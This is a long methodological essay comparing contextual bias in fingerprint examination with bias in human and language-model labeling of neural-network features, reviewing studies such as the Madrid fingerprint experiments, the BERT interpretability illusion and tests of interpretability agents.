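A colleague asked each examiner to compare a pair of prints, saying it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. Each examiner actually received a different pair, one they had declared a match in real casework in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study, had confirmed that all five pairs matched. The participants had unlimited time and their usual equipment, and were told to ignore the background information and judge only the prints.

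One examiner again declared a match. Three now declared a definite non-match, and one said that there was too little information to decide.

Each examiner's new judgment was compared only with their own earlier one, so differences in skill or strictness between examiners cannot explain the result. Dror told Pacific Standard, in *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, that he had wanted the same expert to judge exactly the same fingerprint in a different context. But about five years passed between the two judgments, and the experiment did not include old pairs shown again without a story. Some examiners change their minds about a difficult print without any prompting, and this design cannot distinguish them from those who changed because of the Madrid story.

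The sample is also very small. Four of the five experts changed their judgments, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of experts who would change runs from about 28 percent to over 99 percent. Dror and colleagues reply that if they had tested ten times as many experts and none of the additional experts had changed their judgments, roughly 10 percent would still have proved susceptible (the exact figure is 4 of 50, or 8 percent). This is a fair defense of the claim that experts can be susceptible, but it doesn't estimate how many are, and it assumes that context caused all four changes.

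Another objection is that telling the examiners the pair was the FBI's best-known wrong match nearly gave them the answer. Anyone who believed it could reasonably have said "non-match" without looking at the prints. The examiners had agreed to judge the prints alone, so their verdicts still count against them. But we can infer little from the result about weaker hints, such as hearing that detectives would welcome a match, and Dror and colleagues called the context strong and asked for subtler experiments. The equivalent for a labeler would be a colleague's remark that another team has already proved that the feature has nothing to do with deception, which is a much stronger hint than a safety team's vague hope of finding something.

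### A follow-up with controls

Dror and Charlton (2006) answered several of these objections in a second experiment. Six examiners each received eight pairs of prints from their own past casework, half of which they had originally judged to be matches and half exclusions. Four pairs had no special context. The other four came with routine case information that conflicted with the examiner's earlier decision, such as a confession by a suspect whose print the examiner had excluded, or an alibi for one whose print had matched.

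The examiners changed six of their 48 decisions, or 12.5 percent. Two of the six examiners changed none. The Scotsman reported that the biasing context had led the other four to change their minds, one of them three times. According to Stevenage and Bennett, only three examiners changed decisions in the direction the context suggested. If both counts are right, the fourth examiner probably changed a decision that had no misleading context. Even if all six changes had come from the 24 decisions with added context, the rate would be 25 percent, far below the 80 percent in the Madrid experiment. The changes clustered on difficult pairs.

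The lower figure is more useful because confessions and alibis are what examiners hear about in ordinary work. Before-and-after comparisons without controls are hard to trust, because if experienced examiners sometimes reverse themselves on the same print for no apparent reason, that inconsistency will account for some of the apparent effect of a briefing.

Hall and Player (2008) tested many more experts and found no clear effect. According to Stevenage and Bennett, 70 fingerprint experts examined a pair of prints in connection with either a forgery or a murder. The experts felt that the context had affected their decisions, but the two groups made much the same decisions. Critics have objected that some participants may not have noticed the context, that they could have talked to one another, and that experts who know they are being tested may answer defensively. The first objection is hard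 to reconcile with the experts' reports that the context affected them. The last is more serious, though it applies to many experiments in this field, including some that found an effect. In another experiment, expert examiners and students received varying amounts of case information before comparing fingerprints and footwear impressions, and the results also suggested that withholding the information had no effect.

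The null result contradicts Dror and Charlton less directly than it first appears to, because the two studies tested different kinds of context. A murder is more upsetting than a forgery, but neither crime implies that the suspect did it, whereas a confession does. Emotional context may have little effect on experts while context that favors a particular answer has more, but this is uncertain because one side of the comparison had only six examiners.

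### Checking a colleague's conclusion

Research on verification is relevant to feature labels because a second labeler who checks a published label normally reads it first. In a small study of six experts by Langenburg (2009), summarized by Stevenage and Bennett, examiners verified decisions while knowing both the original decision and who had made it. They caught all nine false matches but repeated all six errors in which the first examiner had wrongly excluded a matching print.

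Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, ran a larger experiment in which 43 experts and 86 novices each verified six comparisons, three of matching pairs and three of non-matching pairs. A third of the participants saw no earlier conclusions. Another third saw conclusions that supposedly came from trained examiners. The rest received conclusions and case information from an internationally recognized expert, who let them believe the case was his own.

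The novices tended to follow what they had been told. The experts were also influenced, but not toward error. They gave many more "inconclusive" answers when the earlier examiner, a famous colleague, had also been cautious, and they were less influenced when he had been certain.

Neither study supports the idea that expert verifiers simply endorse false matches, which is what some of the panel believed had happened to Mayfield. Moving toward "inconclusive" is still a bias, since the prints had not become any harder to read. It deprives the court of evidence when the print matches, and deprives an innocent suspect of an exclusion that could have cleared him when it does not. A single figure for "bias" that combined every kind of change would have hidden the difference between how experts and novices changed their judgments, and a laboratory needs to know the direction of its examiners' changes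 to choose a remedy.

### Judging a print alone or beside another

Before comparing prints, an examiner decides whether the latent print is good enough to use. That decision should depend only on the latent print. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim (2013) tested whether it does in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, by showing examiners latent prints either alone or beside a known print. Stevenage and Bennett report that 24 experts took part.

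The examiners were less inclined to treat the latent print as suitable, and more likely to treat its quality as questionable, when the known print came from the same finger than when it came from a different one. Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues had expected the effect mainly in borderline cases, but it persisted for latent prints that were clearly good or clearly bad.

Part of this may come from how the researchers measured suitability. Examiners who saw only the latent print rated it suitable, questionable or unsuitable. For examiners who saw two prints, the researchers inferred suitability from the verdict on the comparison, counting "match" or "non-match" as suitable and "inconclusive" as questionable. But ruling a finger out takes much less evidence than identifying it. A single clear discrepancy may justify a "non-match" even on a poor print, while the same print compared with its true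 source may justify only "inconclusive". Examiners with no bias could therefore produce at least some of the pattern.

The second experiment avoids this problem because every examiner judged the latent print on its own, and only what they knew of a colleague's verdict varied. Examiners were more likely to call a print unsuitable if they learned that a colleague had done so, but learning that a colleague had called it suitable made no difference. Colleagues' verdicts thus made examiners more cautious but not more confident, much as in Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim's verification experiment. In a third experiment, examiners were told that the print came from a major case in which a colleague had already made an identification, and they still tended to reject the prints that had seemed unsuitable without this information. Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues also found weaker effects among examiners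 with a professional certificate. They suggest that training may help, though people who seek certificates may also differ in other ways.

Other studies of this first stage have mixed results. Schiffer and Champod's *The potential (negative) influence of observational biases at the analysis stage* reports tests of whether case information and the availability of a known print influenced forensic science students. Later papers cite it as evidence that the stage is fairly robust to bias. However, Earwaker and colleagues (2015) had participants judge the same 20 prints as if they came from a murder and from a theft from a car. Participants accepted more poor prints in the murder case and discarded more good ones in the theft case.

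Dror, Champod and colleagues (2011) had examiners mark the points on a latent print, the task that went wrong in the Mayfield case. Examiners marked fewer points when a matching known print lay beside the latent print than when they saw the latent print alone, whereas the Mayfield examiner added points. These results are compatible, because a known print can draw an examiner's attention to particular areas, and an examiner who looks only there may miss some points and imagine others. The study also found that the number of points marked varied between examiners, and from one occasion to the next for the same examiner. Researchers need to measure that variation before they can attribute a change to the known print.

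### Knowing the DNA result

Stevenage and Bennett studied how knowing the result of another test affects an examiner's judgment. They gave 48 volunteers, mostly students, a short training session based on interviews with 12 working analysts. Each volunteer then judged 72 pairs of prints, half of them from the same finger. Each pair came with a message saying that a DNA test in the same invented murder inquiry had linked the suspect to the crime, had failed to link him, or was unclear. The messages were right as often as they were wrong. Half the participants had unlimited time to look at each pair, and the others had two seconds.

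Participants answered 85 percent of the pairs correctly when they had unlimited time and an unclear DNA result. With unlimited time, a misleading DNA result did not harm their judgment of matching pairs, but a false DNA match made them worse at recognizing non-matching ones. With only two seconds, a misleading result also made them worse at judging matching pairs. A correct DNA result helped where performance was weakest. Participants already leaned toward "match" before they received any DNA evidence.

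A shift in the students' threshold for declaring a match could produce this pattern by itself. Stevenage and Bennett analyzed accuracy, not discrimination, so their results do not show whether the students' ability to tell matching prints from non-matching ones had changed or only their threshold.

The two-second limit is the obvious weakness, and the researchers concede that it made the task much less like real work. The participants were also beginners. But the experiment adds a kind of context that looks more like good evidence than a lurid crime does. An examiner who gives a real DNA match its due weight risks the same double counting as in the Sutton case. A labeler could do the same with an earlier experiment in which steering seemed to change how often the model lied.

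### Hard prints and ordinary mistakes

Bias shows up mostly when the comparison is difficult. In an early experiment by Dror and colleagues (2005), 27 students judged pairs of prints in 96 trials, some with photographs of stolen goods and some with graphic photographs of injuries. In the most extreme condition, the words "guilty" and "same" also flashed up too briefly to be read consciously. The students declared more matches as the material became more emotional, but only when the prints were ambiguous. Experimenters studying bias therefore have good reason to choose hard prints, or to make easy ones hard. Their percentages apply to those prints and would overestimate the rate of bias across all casework.

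A laboratory that removed all case information would still make ordinary mistakes like those in Robson and colleagues' test of skill. A few striking experiments on bias can easily draw attention away from these mistakes.

Biased errors are more dangerous than their number suggests, though, because they tend to occur together. Suppose two examiners each wrongly match 12 percent of difficult non-matching pairs, the rate in that test, and suppose their errors are independent. Both will be wrong about the same pair

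0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percent of the time, and a rule that requires two agreeing examiners will remove most false matches. If the second examiner always follows the first, the rate stays at 12 percent and the second signature is worthless. Real examiners will fall somewhere in between. Some prints are confusing to everyone, so their errors would be related even if neither knew what the other thought. In the Mayfield case an unusual resemblance and a known conclusion pushed in the same direction, and nobody can now say how much each contributed to the four wrong opinions.

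### From prints to features

The mechanism in the Mayfield case applies quite directly to feature labeling. A labeler with "lying" in mind can reread the invented excerpts and find the witness evasive or the columnist's correction a little too smooth, just as the FBI examiner reexamined the latent print and found ridge endings where he had first seen splits. The danger is greatest when a team starts with a concept, searches a large dictionary for the nearest feature, and asks a labeler whether it fits. The search turns up a convincing near-match, and the labeler already knows from the concept which details to look for.

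If ambiguity makes judgments more open to expectation, labeling features should be more prone to bias than comparing fingerprints. Fingerprint examiners can compare the points where ridges end or split, whereas ten excerpts from web text can have dozens of things in common. This is a prediction from the fingerprint work, not yet a finding about features. The experiments' figures apply even less well to features. Four of five decisions changed in the Madrid experiment and six of 48 in its successor, but neither figure estimates how many feature labels would change with a different briefing.

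It is also unclear whether labelers are more like the experts or the novices in the verification experiment. A colleague's opinion made the experts more cautious, while the novices were more easily led into mistakes. Fingerprint experts have years of practice, professional standards and certification. A researcher may know a great deal about neural networks but have no comparable training in naming features, so the novices may be the better guide. The experts could also answer "inconclusive", but if a labeling procedure requires a phrase for every feature, even an unsure labeler has to write something.

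The main difference between the two tasks is that a fingerprint has a source, while a feature has no equivalent against which to check a label. Three FBI examiners and an outside expert had all accepted the wrong identification before the Spanish police found Daoud. Investigators could then compare his print with the other two and count the five points that were not there. For a feature, "corrections" may describe most of what activates it and "admissions of fault" may describe the strongest examples, while neither phrase fits its effect on the model's output. Two labelers can therefore disagree without either being wrong, and a label can be too broad, too narrow or merely slanted. The closest forensic comparison may be the classification of skeletons, although even there the dead person had an actual age. Nakhaeizadeh, Dror and Morgan (2014), whom Stevenage and Bennett cite, found that DNA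 results strongly influenced judgments of sex, ancestry and age at death from the same remains.

For most features, then, an experimenter cannot count mistakes. The experimenter can still compare labels written under different briefings, but must also measure how much labelers differ when they get the same briefing.

A wrong feature label is easier to correct than a wrong fingerprint identification, provided that somebody tries. A researcher can run as much new text through the model as she likes, steer the feature, and repeat the test, while a fingerprint examiner has one latent print and can't get another. Mayfield went free because a second police force examined the print independently, disagreed with the identification, and kept looking until it found the man who had left it.

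## Experiments with people who read features

For most features nobody can say which label is correct, but researchers can still mix in foils, such as ten sentences drawn at random, and count how often readers find a pattern in them. The more often they do, the weaker the evidence when they report a pattern in a real feature.

### Patterns in BERT and in random text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's final layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model: questions from the website Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each neuron, they read the ten top-activating sentences in each dataset.

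Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning within each dataset, but that meaning changed from one dataset to another. The Quora questions that activated it most asked what a song meant. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences opened with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, characters took things out of pockets and briefcases, including a business card and a walkie-talkie. A labeler who saw only one of these datasets would have had little reason to doubt the label. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

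To find out how often people see such patterns, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences themselves. Each set contained the top-activating sentences for a neuron, the top-activating sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary combination of the 768 numbers), or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were top-activating or random.

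| Material | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Rate for one reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 84% |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 91% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 | 11 | 14 | 33% |

The last column follows from the others. When the annotators split, one of the two had reported a pattern, so a split counts as half. For neurons this gives (20 + 1)/25, or 84 percent. A single reader's report of a pattern is therefore

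0.84 / 0.33 ≈ 2.6

times as probable for a neuron as for random text. That is weak evidence, slightly less than the 3 to 1 assumed earlier for the invented excerpts about lying. Compared with a random direction the ratio is 0.84/0.91, or about 0.9, so the report is no evidence at all that the reader is looking at a neuron. These figures are rough. With only 29 random sets, the true rate of false alarms could easily be 25 or 45 percent.

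Adding a second reader helps distinguish neurons from random text. Both annotators found a pattern for 80 percent of the neurons and 14 percent of the random sets. Chance would produce most of that 14 percent, although Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that it reflects topics that recur within each dataset. If two readers each see a pattern in a third of random sets, independently, both will see one in about 11 percent, or three sets out of 29. The two annotators both saw one in four sets, and they did not have to agree on what the pattern was.

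Neither a second reader nor blinding keeps people from finding patterns in random directions, because the patterns really are in the sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten that lie furthest in almost any direction tend to be neighbors and to share a subject or a style. The four datasets also occupy separate regions of BERT's space, so the same neuron shows a different pattern in each one.

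A random direction can still have some meaning, however. The researchers also found directions along which certain words became steadily more or less common, sometimes in all four datasets. Their experiment shows that people could interpret an arbitrary direction as easily as a neuron, but not whether either has a meaning that holds for all text. It also did not directly test SAE features.

The researchers counted a property as a pattern only if at least three of the ten sentences shared it. The patterns annotators found in random text covered about five sentences on average, compared with nearly seven for neurons and random directions. Readers would therefore learn more from a label if it came with the number of excerpts it fits.

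A label also depends partly on who writes it. The strictest of the six annotators found 0.56 patterns per direction and the most generous found 1.6 (a set could have more than one). They did not all judge the same sets, so chance may explain part of the difference. Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that some patterns came from an annotator's "(overactive) imagination", but the most generous annotator may also have been the most observant. Deciding between these explanations would require a false-alarm rate for each annotator.

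### The blinded rater in Anthropic's study

Bricken and colleagues tested their central claim, that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons, partly with a blinded rater. The rater, Adam Jermyn, was an author of the paper and had helped write the scoring rubric. The researchers had noticed that neurons often seem to have one meaning if a reader looks only at the strongest examples, so they divided each activation range into 11 equal intervals and had him score intervals separately.

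Jermyn formed an interpretation from the text that activated a feature or neuron and from the words it made the model more likely to produce next. He then gave the interpretation up to 3 points for his confidence in it, 5 for its fit with the activating words, 3 for its fit with the promoted words and 3 for its specificity, for a maximum of 14. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

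The rater was presumably not told whether he was looking at a feature or a neuron, but he may have been able to guess from the excerpts. An experienced researcher who sees citations, Korean text and web requests together has good reason to suspect a neuron. If he also expects neurons to be uninterpretable, he may stop looking for a pattern sooner. Still, it is hard to believe that this produced the whole difference between 12 and 0. Features also did better in tests that used a language model in place of the human rater.

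The score of 12 is harder to interpret than the difference, because Jermyn judged how well the evidence fitted an interpretation he had just thought of himself. Hiding the source of the excerpts does not protect against that kind of confirmation bias. A labeler who reads the ten invented excerpts as "lying" might honestly give that label high marks for confidence, fit and specificity. The check against promoted words would help only if those words distinguished lies from corrections.

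The paper also describes a control for patterns that come from the data rather than the model. The researchers randomly shuffled the model's weights, trained an autoencoder on the result, and tried to interpret its features. Some responded to a single word, such as "file", but the researchers could make little sense of the others. This is reassuring because arbitrary directions in BERT had looked as meaningful as neurons. But the researchers read the features informally and wanted the real ones to look better. A blind comparison of features from the real and shuffled models would test for patterns from the data more convincingly than the comparison with neurons.

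### Tests with a right answer

Other researchers have tested how well people predict activations, which avoids having to judge interpretations. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied channels in an image-recognition network, which are groups of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in an image. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then had to pick which of two new photographs activated it strongly.

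Participants were right 92 percent of the time when the reference images were photographs, and 82 percent when they were synthetic images generated to activate the channel as strongly as possible. Guessing would give 50 percent. Participants did not know which layer a channel came from or which of the two new photographs was correct, but they could see whether the reference images were synthetic. They also learned the right answer after each trial, so they could improve, whereas people who label real features rarely get such feedback.

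The researchers expected people who knew about such networks to do better than laypeople, but found no significant difference. With 33 participants across the two experiments, they could have missed a modest advantage. The result still fits the earlier suspicion that knowing a lot about neural networks doesn't give a labeler the kind of skill that fingerprint examiners acquire. The researchers also found only a small, non-significant difference between channels that others had picked out as especially interpretable and channels chosen at random.

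In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, with over 1,900 crowd workers and 767 units from nine image models. With photographs as references, participants chose correctly about 80 percent of the time, and newer or larger models were no easier to interpret. The two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the entire dataset. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. Participants had understood the strongest examples but little about how the unit behaved otherwise.

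Zimmermann and colleagues explained the task to participants but did not suggest a strategy, such as attending to colors or shapes, because they feared this would bias the results. The precaution was sensible, but they gave no group such a hint, so we can't tell from the 130,000 responses whether a hint would have biased them.

Participants who tend to see patterns everywhere gain no advantage in a forced-choice test, because they must still pick one photograph and their eagerness does not make it correct. But participants can sometimes choose correctly without knowing what strongly activates the unit, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues showed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* with a control experiment on two of the same models. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the activation range, which carried almost no information about what the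 unit responds to. Scores should have dropped to 50 percent, but they were 53 percent for one model and 60 percent for the other, because participants could still use the weakly activating images to rule out a wrong answer.

This reverses the order of the two models. ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B32 on the original test, 83 percent to 80, but it is 23 points above its own baseline, while ViT-B32 is 27 points above its baseline. The uninformative images work as foils, much like the random sentences for BERT. Without them, the advantage gained by process of elimination looks like understanding.

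Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the idea to text. They showed a reader five excerpts, four that activated an SAE feature and one intruder that did not, and asked for the intruder. The researchers themselves were the readers. Highlighting marked the words where the feature was active in the four excerpts, and random words in the intruder. The readers did not know how strongly the excerpts activated the feature, and they saw the features in random order so that they would not learn a feature over several trials.

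Participants found the intruder 65 percent of the time across 56 features, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and 78 percent of the time for the strongest examples. A third of the features scored above 80 percent, so people can clearly recognize something in many of them, but about one in seven scored below 30 percent. When two people judged a smaller set of 40 features, their scores correlated at 0.87, although each saw only three to five trials per feature.

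The researchers graded their own autoencoders, but that matters less in this design because hoping for a good score does not help anyone find the intruder. However, the test measures only whether a feature has a recognizable pattern, not whether a label describes that pattern correctly. If four of the invented excerpts about retracted statements appeared beside a recipe, a labeler who thought "lying" and one who thought "corrections" would both pick the recipe. Most tests that leave out the label have the same limit, so they can't detect bias in the choice of label, where expectation can have the most influence.

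### Believing an explanation

People who read a published label often decide whether to believe a claim shown with evidence for it, rather than finding a pattern themselves. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied a similar situation with 950 crowd workers. Their experiments concerned explanations of single predictions by image classifiers, so they apply to feature labels only by analogy.

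In one task, participants saw a photograph, the model's prediction and an explanation of it. The explanation was either a heatmap of the regions that supposedly mattered or a set of similar patches from other photographs. The researchers hid the names of the predicted classes so that participants who recognized a bird could not answer without using the explanation. Participants did not know whether the prediction was right.

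Participants believed between 66 and 76 percent of the correct predictions and between 54 and 67 percent of the wrong ones, depending on the method and dataset. With the worst heatmaps, they believed correct and wrong predictions almost equally often. Even with the best method, they were only about 1.4 times as likely to believe a correct prediction as a wrong one, so their belief was weaker evidence than a report of a pattern in BERT.

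Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but their experiment does not establish the cause. Participants may have already believed that models are usually right, or may have preferred to agree when they were unsure. To show that the explanations themselves produced the belief, the researchers would have needed a group that judged the predictions without seeing an explanation. They reasonably left that group out because the class names were hidden, so its members would have had no basis for judging. The experiment does show that people often accept a wrong claim when it comes with a plausible explanation.

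Showing rival explanations side by side helped in some cases. Participants saw four predictions with their explanations and had to choose the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. With the best method for bird photographs, they chose correctly 71 percent of the time when the model had classified the photograph correctly, but only 26 percent when it had not. By analogy, a labeler who sees "lying" and "corrections" together may choose better than one who has to accept or reject "lying", but only if the excerpts differ in ways that favor the right label.

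The researchers also ran a version of this task in which participants saw the true class of the photograph. For the two heatmap methods they tested, accuracy on correctly classified photographs fell from 51 to 49 percent and from 38 to 35 percent. Each study had 50 participants whose scores varied widely, so these differences could easily be due to chance. This is one of the few experiments that gave some readers more information than others and compared the results. The extra information was true, though, and the worry about feature labels concerns false or loaded suggestions.

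### Asking people for names

Participants in the forced-choice tests did not have to put a feature into words, as they would to label it. Colin and colleagues therefore tested whether people could locate and describe SAE features from six image models. Each participant saw nine photographs that activated a feature, heatmaps showing where it was active in each one, and a synthetic image. Some participants then clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were given no suggested name and had no second image to eliminate. The analysis covers 377 people who passed the quality checks.

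The median score for locating features ranged from 71 to 86 depending on the model, on a scale where random clicking scores 50. The researchers scored the descriptions with CLIP, a model that places words and images in a common space, by measuring how close each description lay to the relevant parts of the photographs. The median scores were between 0.25 and 0.27, compared with an average of about 0.19 for a description of some other feature and about 0.35 for the best descriptions. So people's descriptions had some relation to the features, but usually scored well below the best.

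An automatic scorer avoids the bias of a person invested in a particular label, but it may be biased in other ways. CLIP, the scorer, was also one of the six models tested, and its features received the highest naming score among the four newer models, by a small margin that a different scorer might not have reproduced. A measure of visual resemblance also couldn't settle a dispute like the one between "lying" and "corrections", which depends on intention rather than appearance.

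A labeler's confidence can be misleading. Participants were most confident about the features of a model called DINOv2, averaging 3.68 out of 5, but those features came last in the locating test and second to last in the naming test. Confidence made up 3 of the 14 points in Anthropic's rubric, and if the same mismatch occurs in text, those points may go to features that only seem interpretable.

Studies that ask people to name features tend to be small because the work is slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 initial participants were given two features. For each one, they looked at five photographs that strongly activated it, named what the photographs had in common, and predicted how strongly parts of ten other photographs would activate it. The researchers knew that one feature responded to bare branches and the other to bodies of water, but didn't tell the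 participants. Participants took 25 minutes on average to finish both features. At that pace, one person would need over 40 hours for a search of 200 candidates like the one described earlier.

This cost explains why some studies use a few human readers mainly to check a language model. For *C²R* (2026), a paper on training SAEs, three annotators repeated GPT-5-mini's labeling and prediction task on 30 features and made 450 predictions each. Their answers matched the model's 97.3 percent of the time, but the correlation between human and model scores was 0.74. Raw agreement can be very high when most of the answers are easy, so the correlation is probably the better guide to how similar their judgments are on difficult features.

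Barez and colleagues recommend having several people write explanations of the same feature and measuring how well they agree, though they warn that human studies are expensive and that an explanation clear to a specialist may be unclear to others. Measuring agreement shows how much a label depends on who wrote it, and the results from the BERT annotators suggest it can depend a lot. But labelers may agree only because they share an expectation.

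### Separating the label from the test

A different approach lets people test labels without knowing how the feature behaves. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a crowdsourced study by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, compared five automatic methods for labeling neurons in image models. Raters marked which images contained the concept named in a label, and the researchers could then compare those marks with the neuron's activations. A rater can judge whether a photograph contains water without knowing how strongly the neuron responded to it.

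The study covered 200 neurons, each with a label from every method, for a total of 1,000 neuron-label pairs. Raters judged 90 images per neuron, with two raters per image, and some of the images were well below the top of the activation range. As with text features, methods that used only the strongest activations produced labels too specific for the weaker ones. A test limited to the strongest examples would not have revealed this problem and would have given the labels higher scores for their precision.

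All of this cost $720. Oikarinen and colleagues kept the cost down by choosing the most informative images, which cut the number needed by a factor of about 13, and by combining ratings in a way that allows for raters' mistakes, which cut the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Without these methods, the same accuracy would have cost roughly forty times as much, or nearly $29,000. Cost is therefore a weaker excuse for skipping human tests than it used to be, at least for images.

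The separation works best when the concept is clear. Two people will usually agree on whether a photograph shows water. But if the label is "lying" and the text is the husband's admission that he never went to the conference, the rater has to decide whether admitting a lie counts as lying. A rater who knows what the team hopes to find could decide in the team's favor without seeing an activation. The raters would need a definition written by someone who does not know which excerpts activated the feature.

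### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A limited literature search found no experiment that gives human labelers the same features with a randomly chosen hypothesis or suggested label. This is the main gap in the evidence, because without such an experiment no one can say how often a labeler who expects deception writes "lying" where an uninformed labeler would write "corrections".

The existing studies cannot show how much expectation biases readers, partly because they blinded every reader. Blinding protects the result, but it also removes the comparison needed to measure the bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not let any annotator know which sets were random. If half of them had known, or had believed something false about the sets, the difference between the two halves would have measured the bias. The studies do suggest that expectation could have an effect, since a reader who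 finds a pattern in a third of random sets without encouragement could presumably find more with some.

The closest evidence on suggested labels comes from people who sort text into fixed categories. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) compared annotators who received a model's suggestions with annotators who received none. The concern was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. One group accepted 73 percent of the suggestions in the first round and 72 percent in the second, and another accepted 68 and then 69 percent. The researchers conclude that annotators remained critical and became more consistent.

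The steady acceptance rates suggest that people were not growing careless as they came to trust the model. But the rates don't measure anchoring, since a person may accept 70 percent of suggestions simply because about 70 percent are right. Measuring it would require knowing how often unaided annotators chose the same category for the same text, and preferably including some deliberately wrong suggestions. The greater consistency is also ambiguous, because a shared suggestion can make annotators agree on a mistake.

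These annotators could also reject a suggestion fairly easily, because they chose from a short list of labels. In ten cases they replaced "Refute" with "Unrelated". Someone labeling a feature has no such list, so if she doubts that the feature tracks lying, she has to think of an alternative like "corrections" herself, and "lying" is her only label until she does.

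## Experiments with language models as labelers

Language models now write most labels. They are in one respect easier to study than human labelers, because all of a model's information about a project comes from its prompt or its training, and researchers control the whole prompt. They have much less control over the training data, which may include a published description of the component they want labeled.

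### What the labeler is shown

Paulo and colleagues give their labeler little beyond excerpts, the tokens that activate the feature, and the activation strengths. Systems that label circuit components usually provide more. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such a system around an agent, a language model that chooses its own experiments and revises its hypotheses over several rounds. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and labeled the components of six circuits that other researchers had already described. For an attention head, the prompt gave example sentences from the task, the head's layer and number, and some first results. The agent could then request data on which earlier words the head attended to, which next words its output favored, and how the model's prediction changed when the head's output was replaced with its output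 from a different sentence. It made about 14 such requests per component.

The sentences pass Thompson's test for task relevance because the results depend on them. The layer probably passes too, since the output of an early head is usually harder to put into words. The head's number within its layer fails, because the order of heads in a layer is arbitrary and renumbering them would not change what the network does. The number helps only if the labeler can look up the head in a paper or remember it.

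Earlier hypotheses are harder to classify. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent whose prompt lists its conclusions about the components it has already examined. A correct conclusion helps by telling the agent what signal the next component receives, but a wrong one can carry over into the next label, and the two labels will then seem to support each other.

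Instructions can also bias a labeler. Haklay and colleagues' prompt tells the labeler to give a single hypothesis that fits most of the sentences, so it has little opportunity to report that a head has no consistent role.

### Remembering the published answer

One of the six circuits performs indirect object identification, the task about Mary and John, in the small language model GPT-2. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about this circuit, without letting it run experiments. The answer they print lists 16 of the circuit's 18 heads under their published roles, each with its layer and number, though it also puts two heads in the wrong group. The labeling prompt gave Claude the same layers and numbers.

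Little in Claude's later work revealed this knowledge. While analyzing the heads, it did not say that it recognized the task, and most of its labels avoided the original paper's vocabulary. The exception came from a simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for a label in a single pass. Its label for head 9 in layer 9 included a "name mover" pattern, the published term for what that head does. The agent labeled the same head "human recipient identification", which alone would have given a reader no reason to suspect that Claude was recalling the paper.

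But Claude may not have used everything it remembered. Both systems' labels and groupings for this circuit were imperfect. Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of pairs of heads and measured how much the model's output changed, on the theory that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. They scored each grouping on a scale from −1 to 1. The published groups scored 0.21 and random groups −0.28. The agent's groups averaged 0.03 and the single-pass system's −0.08, although the best single-pass run matched the published score. Reciting the published groups would have scored 0.21 every time.

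A labeler that doesn't remember a paper can still reach its answer by guessing from the task, without examining the component. In another of the six tasks, a model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. When asked about this circuit, Claude said in every run that it did not know the published findings, but from a single example sentence it often produced an account broadly consistent with them. There are few sensible ways to do this task, so the task sentences, though legitimate evidence, allow a labeler to write a plausible label before it has looked at the component.

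### Mixing noise into the evidence

To find out whether Claude was reading the evidence or remembering the answer, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the evidence. They shuffled each experimental result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

result shown = (1 − *α*) × original + *α* × shuffled

The labeler receives the true result at *α* = 0 and only the shuffled one at *α* = 1. The experiment on the GPT-2 circuit used seven values of *α*, with three random seeds for each. For both systems, accuracy changed little up to about *α* = 0.7 and then fell substantially.

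A labeler that only recited from memory would have scored equally well at every value, because the prompt still identified the head. The drop in score therefore shows that Claude used the evidence. The flat stretch before the drop is harder to interpret, because a mixing share of 0.7 does less damage than it seems to. Suppose a head puts 0.85 of its attention on Mary in the 14-token sentence about Mary and John, and spreads the rest evenly. (In three of the sentences the agent saw, the recipient's weight was 0.81, 0.87 and 0.87.) The average attention over many such sentences, each shuffled separately, is as follows.

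| *α* | On the recipient's name | On each other token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

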